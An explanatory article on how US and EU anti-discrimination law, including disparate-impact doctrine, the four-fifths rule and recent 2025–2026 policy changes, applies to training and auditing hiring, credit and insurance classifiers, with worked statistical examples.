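# Using anti-discrimination law as a design target for training and auditing classifiers

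## Background on discrimination law and classifiers

Anti-discrimination law restricts how employers, lenders, landlords and insurers may choose among people. Many of these decision-makers now rely partly on a classifier, a model that sorts people into outcomes such as "invite" or "reject". Since about 2008, computer scientists and lawyers have tried to turn the law's tests into numerical criteria that developers can train classifiers to meet and auditors can check. How far this can work depends on how a classifier uses its data and on what judges consider before they find a selection rule discriminatory.

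### How a classifier reaches a decision

Suppose an employer wants software to screen job applications. A developer starts from records of past applicants or employees. Each record pairs some features (schooling, experience, previous jobs) with a label, the outcome that the software should learn to predict: "good performer", say, or "left within a year". Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual procedure from there. The developer picks a family of candidate prediction rules and a loss function, a formula that measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. The computer then searches the family for the rule *h* that makes this sum as small as possible:

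*l*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *l*(*h*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *l*(*h*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)

Here *l* is the loss, and *x*₁ and *y*₁ are the features and label of the first person in the records. The sum runs over people regardless of group, so a rule that is often wrong about a small group and rarely wrong about a large one can have a lower total loss than a rule that does fairly well on both.

Most classifiers return a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will perform well, and the employer invites everyone above a chosen cut-off. The choice of cut-off can change the disparity between groups even when the scores stay the same. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 54 of 100 women score above 0.5, but only 20 of the men and 10 of the women score above 0.7. The women's selection rate (the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome) is nine tenths of the men's with a cut-off of 0.5,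 but half with a cut-off of 0.7.

### Disadvantage without the group in the data

Deleting the columns for race and sex is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other columns, called proxies, often carry much of the same information. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave an example to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Evolv, which sold software for predicting which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, this distance also tracks race. Evolv dropped the feature, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to say how strongly a feature must correlate with group membership before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use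 anyway.

Labels cause a different problem, because many of them record past human decisions. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges, and the developer uses those rejections as labels, the classifier will learn to reject such applicants too. It will also look accurate, because the developer measures accuracy by agreement with the old decisions. In *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker mentions a British medical school whose algorithm learned from previously successful candidates, who were mostly white men, and continued to favour white men.

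Accurate data may still measure the wrong thing. Kirat and colleagues point out that software meant to predict crime learns from arrests, and arrest rates differ by neighbourhood and race. Someone also has to decide what a "good" employee is before any examples can be labelled. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and some definitions can disadvantage a protected group more than others. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

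Thin data is another problem. If few older workers appear in the records, and the ones who excel have different credentials from their younger colleagues, the classifier will mostly learn to recognise excellence in younger workers. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an artificial example in which ordinary training produced a classifier that was correct for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Training that minimised the loss of the worse-off group instead gave 83% and 82%. The data were synthetic, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real hiring, but the gap arises from the sum described above.

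The remedy depends on the source of the problem. More data helps when the sample under-represents a group, but it doesn't correct bad labels. Hacker adds that cleaning biased training data generally raises predictive accuracy, while removing proxies lowers it. That seems right if one measures accuracy against how people would actually perform. But developers often have only the old, biased labels, and a model trained on the cleaned data may well look less accurate when tested against them.

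### Treatment and impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

The main American statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its central provisions, in the US Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), bar an employer from refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". A refusal is unlawful even if the trait was only one of several motivating factors, and an employer cannot use business necessity as a defense for intentional discrimination.

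The closest European concept to disparate treatment is direct discrimination. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive defines it as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, on grounds of a protected trait (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024, *Non-discrimination law in Europe*). Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, warn computer scientists against equating the two, because disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent and direct discrimination does not. European judges also treat a few proxies as the trait itself. The standard example is pregnancy, which is "inseparably linked" to sex.

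Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. For example, a rule barring anyone under 1.70 metres from applying to the police would exclude a large majority of women without mentioning sex, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated such a height rule as indirect discrimination. Most biased classifiers resemble this rule. In Hacker's view, both tainted training data and proxies will generally count as indirect discrimination, so developers have to translate disparate impact law into code far more than disparate treatment law.

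### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three steps

The American doctrine began at a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed black workers there only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma for new hires outside the labour department. When it stopped confining black workers to that department in 1965, it also required a diploma to transfer out. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new hires outside the labour department to achieve satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well. Soon afterwards it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better "inside" jobs by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Like many classifiers, this procedure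 compared scores with cut-offs. The company set the cut-offs near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have screened out about half of all graduates.

Duke Power's diploma and test requirements applied to everybody, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the lack of intent did not make the requirements lawful. It cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of black men, a ratio of about 0.35. It also cited another EEOC case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests, a ratio of about 0.10. The Court inferred the requirements' effect at the plant from these figures, none of which described Duke Power's own applicants.

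The Court rejected the requirements in *Griggs* because nobody could connect them to the work. The company had adopted them without meaningful study because, a vice-president testified, it believed they would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotion. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that "the touchstone is business necessity". He also wrote that Title VII does not require employers to hire the less qualified and that it forbids preference for any group, minority or majority. Anyone adjusting a classifier for one group has to consider these limits too.

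In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) the US Supreme Court lightened the employer's task. The employer now only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that it was wrong. Congress responded in 1991 by writing the doctrine into Title VII, with the burden of proving necessity on the employer. A case now runs in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may challenge the whole process as one practice.
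2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The statute still stands, although a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact.

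The exception in step 1 looks useful to plaintiffs challenging a classifier, since a trained model may combine a great many features into one score. Step 2 is harder for them. Barocas and Selbst split it into two questions: whether the trait the employer seeks is related to the job, and whether the model predicts that trait. Courts differ on how strict to be, but a predictive test need not be perfect. Because classifiers are built to predict, an employer who has chosen a sensible label and trained a competent model already has much of the defence.

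Barocas and Selbst therefore distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". The doctrine can in theory address a model that is inaccurate about a group because of faulty data. It is much less able to address an accurate model that works through proxies, because such a model reflects a real inequality. If that is right, much depends on step 3, where the alternative would be a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning another model that serves the same purpose as well with a smaller disparity.

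### The European test of justification

British politicians learned of the *Griggs* decision on a visit to the United States, Kirat and colleagues report, and Parliament prohibited indirect discrimination in the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 and the Race Relations Act of 1976. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), where a company gave only its full-time staff access to a pension scheme. The rule did not mention sex, but far more women than men worked part-time. The Court held that this would be discrimination unless the company could explain the rule by objective factors unrelated to sex.

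That proviso has grown into the proportionality test, which despite its name has nothing to do with proportional representation. It has four parts, which Tobler (2022), in *Indirect discrimination under directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, explains in a report for the European Commission:

- The aim must be legitimate, which means that it answers a genuine need.
- The means must be suitable, so that they really advance the aim and do so consistently.
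- The means must be necessary, in that no measure with a smaller disparate effect would do the job.
- The means must not be excessive, so that the harm to the group stays in proportion to the value of the aim; judges rarely get as far as this part.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a Dutch case from 2014 that shows how the test is applied. A life insurer set its premiums partly by postcode, because people in poorer areas die earlier. In the Netherlands low income correlates with an immigrant background, so non-white customers paid more on average. The insurer asked the national equality authority whether this was lawful. The authority accepted cheap insurance with little paperwork as a legitimate aim. It found postcodes suitable because two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy. It also found no equally practical alternative that avoided the problem,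 and it judged the disadvantage proportionate, so the insurer could keep using postcodes. No AI was involved, but a pricing model that learned the same pattern on its own would raise the same issues.

European claimants have some advantages over American ones. They do not have to isolate the specific practice that causes the disparity, and they can use statistics but do not have to. Once they raise a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the respondent, who must prove necessity, among other things, whereas under Title VII the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. For a classifier, this difference affects who must look for a better model.

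*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the ban on indirect discrimination closer to a "standard", such as "drive with care", than to a "rule", such as a speed limit. If a developer asks what value a fairness metric must take to satisfy European law, the answer will usually be, as Weerts and colleagues put it, some variation of "it depends".

### How the law became a design target

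Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, studied the if-then rules that software extracts from databases, such as rules for granting credit, and defined when such a rule is discriminatory. They showed that removing the protected traits does not guarantee that the rules are free of discrimination if other background knowledge is available. Their main example was redlining, the practice of refusing services to people who live in certain neighbourhoods. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2010), in *Data mining for discrimination discovery*, then turned the legal categories of direct and indirect discrimination into computing tasks. The software finds direct discrimination by searching the extracted rules, and indirect discrimination by combining those rules with outside information such as census data.

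A few years later, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) gave the American doctrine its own formula in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They started from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in 1978 federal guidelines that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. They noticed that when a selection rule favours one group, its outcomes help predict who belongs to that group. For example, if an employer selects 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, the ratio is exactly 0.8. Guessing that everyone selected is from the majority and everyone rejected is from the minority would be wrong for 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The average error is 45%, slightly better than a coin toss. In general, if the minority's selection rate is β, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an average error of 1/2 − β/8.

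An auditor therefore does not need to see the employer's model. The auditor can try to predict group membership from the other features, and if no predictor gets its error down to that threshold, no classifier that uses those features can breach the four-fifths rule at that selection rate. But failing to find a good predictor does not prove that none exists, and finding one shows only that some classifier could produce a disparity, not that the employer's does. When selection rates are low, the threshold approaches 50% (at β = 8% it is 49%), and the test tells an auditor very little. The formula also covers only step 1. Feldman and colleagues say that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, and that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact.

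Lawyers writing on the subject at the same time were less hopeful about formulas. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) traced the difficulty to an old disagreement about the purpose of anti-discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law exists to stop people from sorting others by race or sex, while on the antisubordination view, it exists to end the inferior position of certain groups. A developer who uses race to shrink a racial disparity goes against the first view to serve the second. Better engineering will not settle this disagreement, and Barocas and Selbst called for a wholesale re-examination of what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

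Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, was more optimistic and proposed "equal protection by design", which would build fairness methods from computer science into the data and code and use data protection law to enforce them. But Hacker conceded that lawmakers still face the hard choice between formal equality, which treats like cases alike, and substantive equality, which takes account of people's different starting positions.

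## Finding out which legal test applies

The legal test a classifier must meet depends on where it operates and what it decides. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants in Chicago and one that prices life insurance in Utrecht come under different laws. Several American tests also changed in 2025 and 2026.

Disparate impact remains part of American law despite those changes, because statutes, regulations and enforcement policy are changed in different ways. Courts interpret a statute such as Title VII, but only Congress can amend it. A regulation is an agency's own rule under a statute, and the agency can withdraw it, often after a period for public comment. Enforcement policy is an agency's choice of which cases to pursue, and a president can change it in a day. The three-step test for disparate impact is in the statute, while the four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on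 Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and can drop.

### The executive order and the Title VI rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin repealing the regulations behind them. It changed enforcement policy immediately but did not amend Title VII.

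The order had more effect under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal money. Title VI does not mention disparate impact, so the test existed only in agency regulations, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce those. The Justice Department repealed its regulations in December 2025, on the ground that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If a school district uses a classifier to flag pupils for discipline, the department will now object only to intentional discrimination.

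### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The most ambitious federal move is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued to the chair of the EEOC on 9 June. The office advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law means. Agencies follow its opinions by convention, but courts don't have to.

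The office's argument starts from the Guidelines, which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, meaning shown by a formal study that it predicts or measures what the job requires. The office says that virtually every procedure has an adverse impact on some group and that validation is a heavy burden. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance, 25 for one showing that a test measures a trait important to the job, and 19 for one showing that its content resembles the work. It is easier for an employer to take race into account to equalize selection rates. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office concludes that the government therefore may not pressure employers into doing so.

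Beyond a few litigated cases, the opinion gives little evidence of how often employers respond in this way. The main case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The worry is more plausible for classifiers than for paper exams, because a developer can retune a model in an afternoon until its impact ratio reaches 0.8. The office regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view would apply to many methods of correcting a model.

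The office reads Title VII narrowly so that the statute can stand. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited a part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to "smoke out" likely intent, and the EEOC's approach needs three corrections.

One makes business necessity easy to prove. A practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court rejected requirements of this kind. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, given the timing of its new tests. That may be true, but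 the Court ruled against the company and left in place the finding that it had no such intent. The presumption also relieves employers of much of the burden of proof that Congress placed on them in 1991.

The correction on causation requires plaintiffs to show, from their first filing onward, that the challenged practice caused the disparity and that outside factors did not. An employer could then argue that unequal schooling, rather than the model, explains why fewer members of a group score well. Under this requirement, the same argument would have endangered the plaintiffs' case in *Griggs*, since the difference in diplomas also began in the schools. The office's account of the three steps also omits the statutory exception for decision processes whose elements can't be separated.

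A plaintiff who proposes an alternative practice must prove that it is available, would have less impact and would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. A rival model that was half a percentage point less accurate would probably fail this test, but one that matched the original at no extra cost might pass. The office takes its language on cost from *Wards Cove*, although Title VII requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The office has some support from before that date, because *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion, but that opinion lacked a majority on the point.

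The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which has its own statute, so these corrections don't apply to a claim that a résumé screener disadvantages older applicants. The office also does not object to using statistics as evidence of intent, so a large unexplained disparity can still support a claim of disparate treatment.

### What the agencies have withdrawn

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, soon acted on the opinion by removing the Guidelines from its regulations. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, dates the change to 31 July 2026 and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis, so an agency that screens applicants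 with a model still has to justify the model's relevance to the job.

A 1965 executive order also required federal contractors to take affirmative action and let the Labor Department seek back pay for victims of discrimination or cancel contracts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the accompanying regulations, including the copy of the Guidelines that applied to contractors, effective 26 October 2026. The department expressly left other agencies' use of the Guidelines unchanged, and contractors remain subject to Title VII like other employers.

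The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has given up disparate-impact cases too. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency argues such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

For most private employers, the EEOC's copy of the Guidelines matters more than any of these. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to withdraw the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, and to separately propose ending the record-keeping duties. By October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, a stage described in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. There is no sign that it had issued the final rule by early December 2026. Until it does, the four-fifths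 rule formally remains in the EEOC's Guidelines, though the Justice Department considers them unlawful.

Rescission would hurt employers as well as help them, because they would still have to prove business necessity but would lose the federal government's standard method for proving it. The National Law Review notes that courts may well keep treating the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive after rescission. An employer who throws away validation records now could therefore need them later.

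The EEOC also voted on 28 October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. It said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to that guidance. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual EEO-1 report, in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. Ending the report would deprive the public of information about who holds which jobs. However, the report was never enough to audit a hiring classifier, because it covers only people already employed and a selection rate requires data on everyone who applied.

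### Private suits and state law

A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII. The applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC but doesn't need the agency to agree with it. Federal policy takes away the EEOC's help with investigation and litigation, which is a serious loss to someone without access to the employer's model or applicant data. Judges will decide such suits under the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. Employers will no doubt cite the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, and some judges may find it persuasive.

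States have their own statutes, which a federal agency cannot repeal. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded to the federal view with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and maintain that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new duties, but companies can use it to see which states intend to keep enforcing existing ones. Both sides agree that disparate impact can "smoke out" hidden intent. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this the only proper purpose of disparate-impact liability, while the attorneys general also want to use it to remove barriers that nobody intended.

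Some states now have rules written for automated decisions. California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply existing state law, including disparate impact, to tools that screen or rank applicants. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence and require employers to keep the data for four years. A developer in California therefore has a legal reason to measure disparities, whatever position federal agencies take on the practice.

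Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The contrast with the Dutch life insurer's use of postcodes shows how much the law can vary with place and sector.

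New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. The rules cover housing, credit and public accommodations as well as employment, and they specifically discuss automated tools. New Jersey did not sign the guidance from the attorneys general, so readers can infer little about a state's law from its absence from that list.

The applicable test is harder to determine in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 was written to require developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and to let only the state attorney general enforce it. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating how to rewrite it. A company using a classifier there should check the act's current text before designing to it. Colorado's general anti-discrimination statute applies in any case.

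Cities can add their own duties, as New York City did with its audit law for hiring tools. The National Law Review advises that, for an employer in several states, the strictest jurisdiction's rules are increasingly the practical minimum.

### Credit and housing

Lending has become the most uncertain area. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating against applicants, but unlike Title VII it has no section with a disparate-impact test. That test came mainly from a regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. In 2026 the bureau changed the regulation so that lenders no longer have to consider disparate impact. Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, reported that housing organisations challenged the change in federal court on 27 May. The bureau planned to apply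 the new rule from 21 July, according to WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what Congress enacted. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion of 12 June for the FTC, concludes that the text concerns a lender's state of mind and so prohibits only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance responds that Congress meant to include disparate impact and that regulators and courts have applied it for decades. It also reports that 96% of the unique public comments on the rule opposed dropping the disparate-impact test, but this political opposition is not evidence of what the statute means.

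The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief asking the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, to rule that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims at all. *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the Chamber's summary of the case, reports that on 4 August the court upheld summary judgment for the defendants on such a claim, finding that the trial judge had not abused his or her discretion. A defendant can win summary judgment simply because the plaintiff lacks evidence, so the result alone doesn't settle whether the statute allows disparate-impact claims in those states. A lender should assume that borrowers can still try one under the statute, with doubtful prospects, and that they may have a better claim under state law.

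The law is more settled for housing because the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In that case, a non-profit group alleged that Texas approved too many tax credits for affordable housing in mostly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs (ABA Banking Journal, 2015). The act also covers home loans, so a mortgage classifier faces a disparate-impact test even if a car-loan classifier does not.

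In the same decision, the Court required plaintiffs to meet a "robust causality requirement" and gave defendants leeway to explain the valid interest behind their policies. The Office of Legal Counsel based much of its reading of Title VII on these safeguards. In housing they are already binding precedent, so they apply to a tenant's challenge to a landlord's screening model whether or not the Office's opinion stands.

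The federal housing department, HUD, is leaving the definition of the test to the courts. According to Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, HUD's reason is that a 2024 Supreme Court decision freed judges from having to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The law firm finds this odd, because courts may still consider an agency's expertise. In practice, developers of housing models must now look to case law for their design target.

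### The European Union

In the EU, the test depends on the protected trait as well as the sector. The equality directives cover racial and ethnic origin most widely, in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services including housing. They cover sex discrimination in employment and most goods and services. They cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment and vocational training. A credit model that disadvantages older borrowers therefore falls outside the directives, although national law may forbid it. Directives bind member states rather than companies, so a claimant normally sues under the national law that implements them.

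The EU's AI Act regulates how providers build certain high-risk systems before anyone uses them, whereas the directives prohibit a result, and claimants invoke them after a classifier has caused a disadvantage. High-risk uses under the Act include recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Under Article 10, the training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. In some circumstances they may process sensitive data to do so.

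Article 10 does not set a permitted level of disparity. Its concept of discrimination comes from the rest of EU law, so the provider still needs the directives and the proportionality test to know what to look for. Compliance with the Act is no defence to a discrimination claim, because a provider can train a model on representative and carefully checked data and still produce a rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. A company can use the provider's documentation to show that it looked for alternatives, and a claimant who obtains it may find evidence that the company knew of a disparity and did not address it.

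The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed their August 2026 start (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The anti-discrimination directives have applied throughout, so a recruiter who uses a biased classifier in 2026 can lose a discrimination case without having breached any high-risk duty.

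The position at the end of 2026 is as follows.

| Setting | Test | Who can enforce it | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, federal law | Disparate treatment and disparate impact under Title VII | Applicants and employees in court; federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact | Plaintiff: the practice causes a disparity. Employer: it is job-related and necessary. Plaintiff: the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative |
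| US schools and programmes funded by the Justice or Education Department | Intentional discrimination under Title VI | The funding department; individuals in court | Intent, for which statistics can be evidence |
| US credit other than home loans | Disparate treatment; disparate impact is in dispute | The CFPB and other regulators for treatment; borrowers in court for either | Different treatment because of a protected trait, or an unjustified disparity if the court accepts such claims |
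| US housing and home loans | Disparate treatment and disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Tenants, buyers, borrowers and housing groups in court | For impact: a policy that causes the disparity, and no valid interest that justifies it or an available alternative with less impact |
| California, Illinois and New Jersey | State disparate-impact law, with specific rules for automated tools | State civil rights agencies, attorneys general and individuals, depending on the state | A discriminatory effect, subject to the defences in state law; in California, bias testing counts as evidence |
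| EU, traits and sectors within the equality directives | Direct and indirect discrimination | Individuals in national courts; equality bodies, with powers that vary by country | Claimant: facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. For indirect discrimination, respondent: a legitimate aim and proportionate means |
| EU high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data-governance duties in the AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | Provider: it examined its data for bias and took appropriate measures |

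## Measuring a disparity with the four-fifths rule and significance tests

Anyone who alleges disparate impact must first show that one group fared worse than another. The usual American measures are the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group rate, and a test of statistical significance. The two can give conflicting results for the same classifier, and both depend on choices that the analyst has to make before calculating either one.

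### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer uses a classifier to choose whom to invite. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. Group B has 400, of whom 120 are qualified. The classifier selects 225 people from A and 90 from B.

The selection rates are 225/600 = 37.5% for A and 90/400 = 22.5% for B, so B's impact ratio is 22.5/37.5 = 0.60. This is well below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. The calculation does not account for who is qualified, unlike fairness measures that compare a classifier's error rates.

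A significance test shows how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. A common version is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied to millions of real job applications. It starts from the selection rate for everyone together, here 315/1,000 = 0.315. If both groups really faced that rate, their observed rates would still differ a little from one batch of applicants to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of those differences:

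√(0.315 × 0.685 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.030

The actual gap is 0.15, so *z* = 0.15/0.030 ≈ 5.0. By convention, a *z* of 1.96 or more is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a *z* of 5 or more less than one time in a million.

Here both measures point the same way. With other numbers of applicants they part:

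| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | *z* | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 of 600 | 90 of 400 | 0.60 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 2,250 of 6,000 | 1,350 of 4,000 | 0.90 | 3.8 | No | Yes |

The second row has the same selection rates as the first, but with so few people, chance could plausibly explain the gap. In the third row the gap is only 3.75 percentage points, but chance would very rarely produce a gap that large among 10,000 applicants.

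The four-fifths rule and the z-test can both mislead. If a screen selects 30% of both groups in the long run and each group has 40 applicants, one group's rate will fall below four fifths of the other's about half the time by chance. If the true rates are instead 37.5% and 22.5%, with the same number of applicants, the z-test will miss this large gap roughly two times in three. With very large samples, the z-test can flag very small differences. If a classifier selected 37.5% of 100,000 people in one group and 37.0% of 100,000 in another, *z* would be 2.3, although few people would call a ratio of 0.99 a serious disparity.

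### A guide for enforcement agencies

The four-fifths rule is in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) publishes in the Code of Federal Regulations. If a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The rule describes how these agencies usually interpret such a ratio. It does not define discrimination for courts or prohibit ratios below four fifths.

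The rest of section 4D qualifies the rule in both directions. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at what happened when others used the same procedure in similar circumstances. Looking at other users' results suits classifiers well, since vendors often sell the same model to several employers.

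In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, the agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies and wrote that it "is not intended as a legal definition". They said the rule does not permit discrimination of up to 20%, because unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the difference in selection rates.

They also gave an example of numbers too small to act on. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black rate would have been higher, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence. In the case of 15 of 40 against 9 of 40, moving one place from A to B gives 14 and 10, which still leaves B behind with a ratio of 0.71. An agency could reasonably treat that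 as adverse impact even though the difference is not significant under the z-test.

The Supreme Court cited pass rates in *Griggs* but set no threshold for them. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the four-fifths rule to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The state published the rule in October 1972, and the federal agencies put it in their joint Guidelines in 1978.

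Technical papers are often unclear about this history. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) introduces the rule straight after the 1971 decision and describes it as a requirement, so a reader could easily confuse the Court's test with the EEOC's number. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test for adverse impact". The rule has never bound judges, though it may well be the number employers calculate most often, and the EEOC is now preparing to withdraw the Guidelines altogether.

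### Choices that change the answer

Lowering the cut-off can raise the impact ratio while hardly narrowing the percentage-point gap between the groups' selection rates. Suppose the classifier in the example then selects 480 people from A (80%) and 264 from B (66%). The ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.825 and passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is still 14 points and *z* is still about 5.0.

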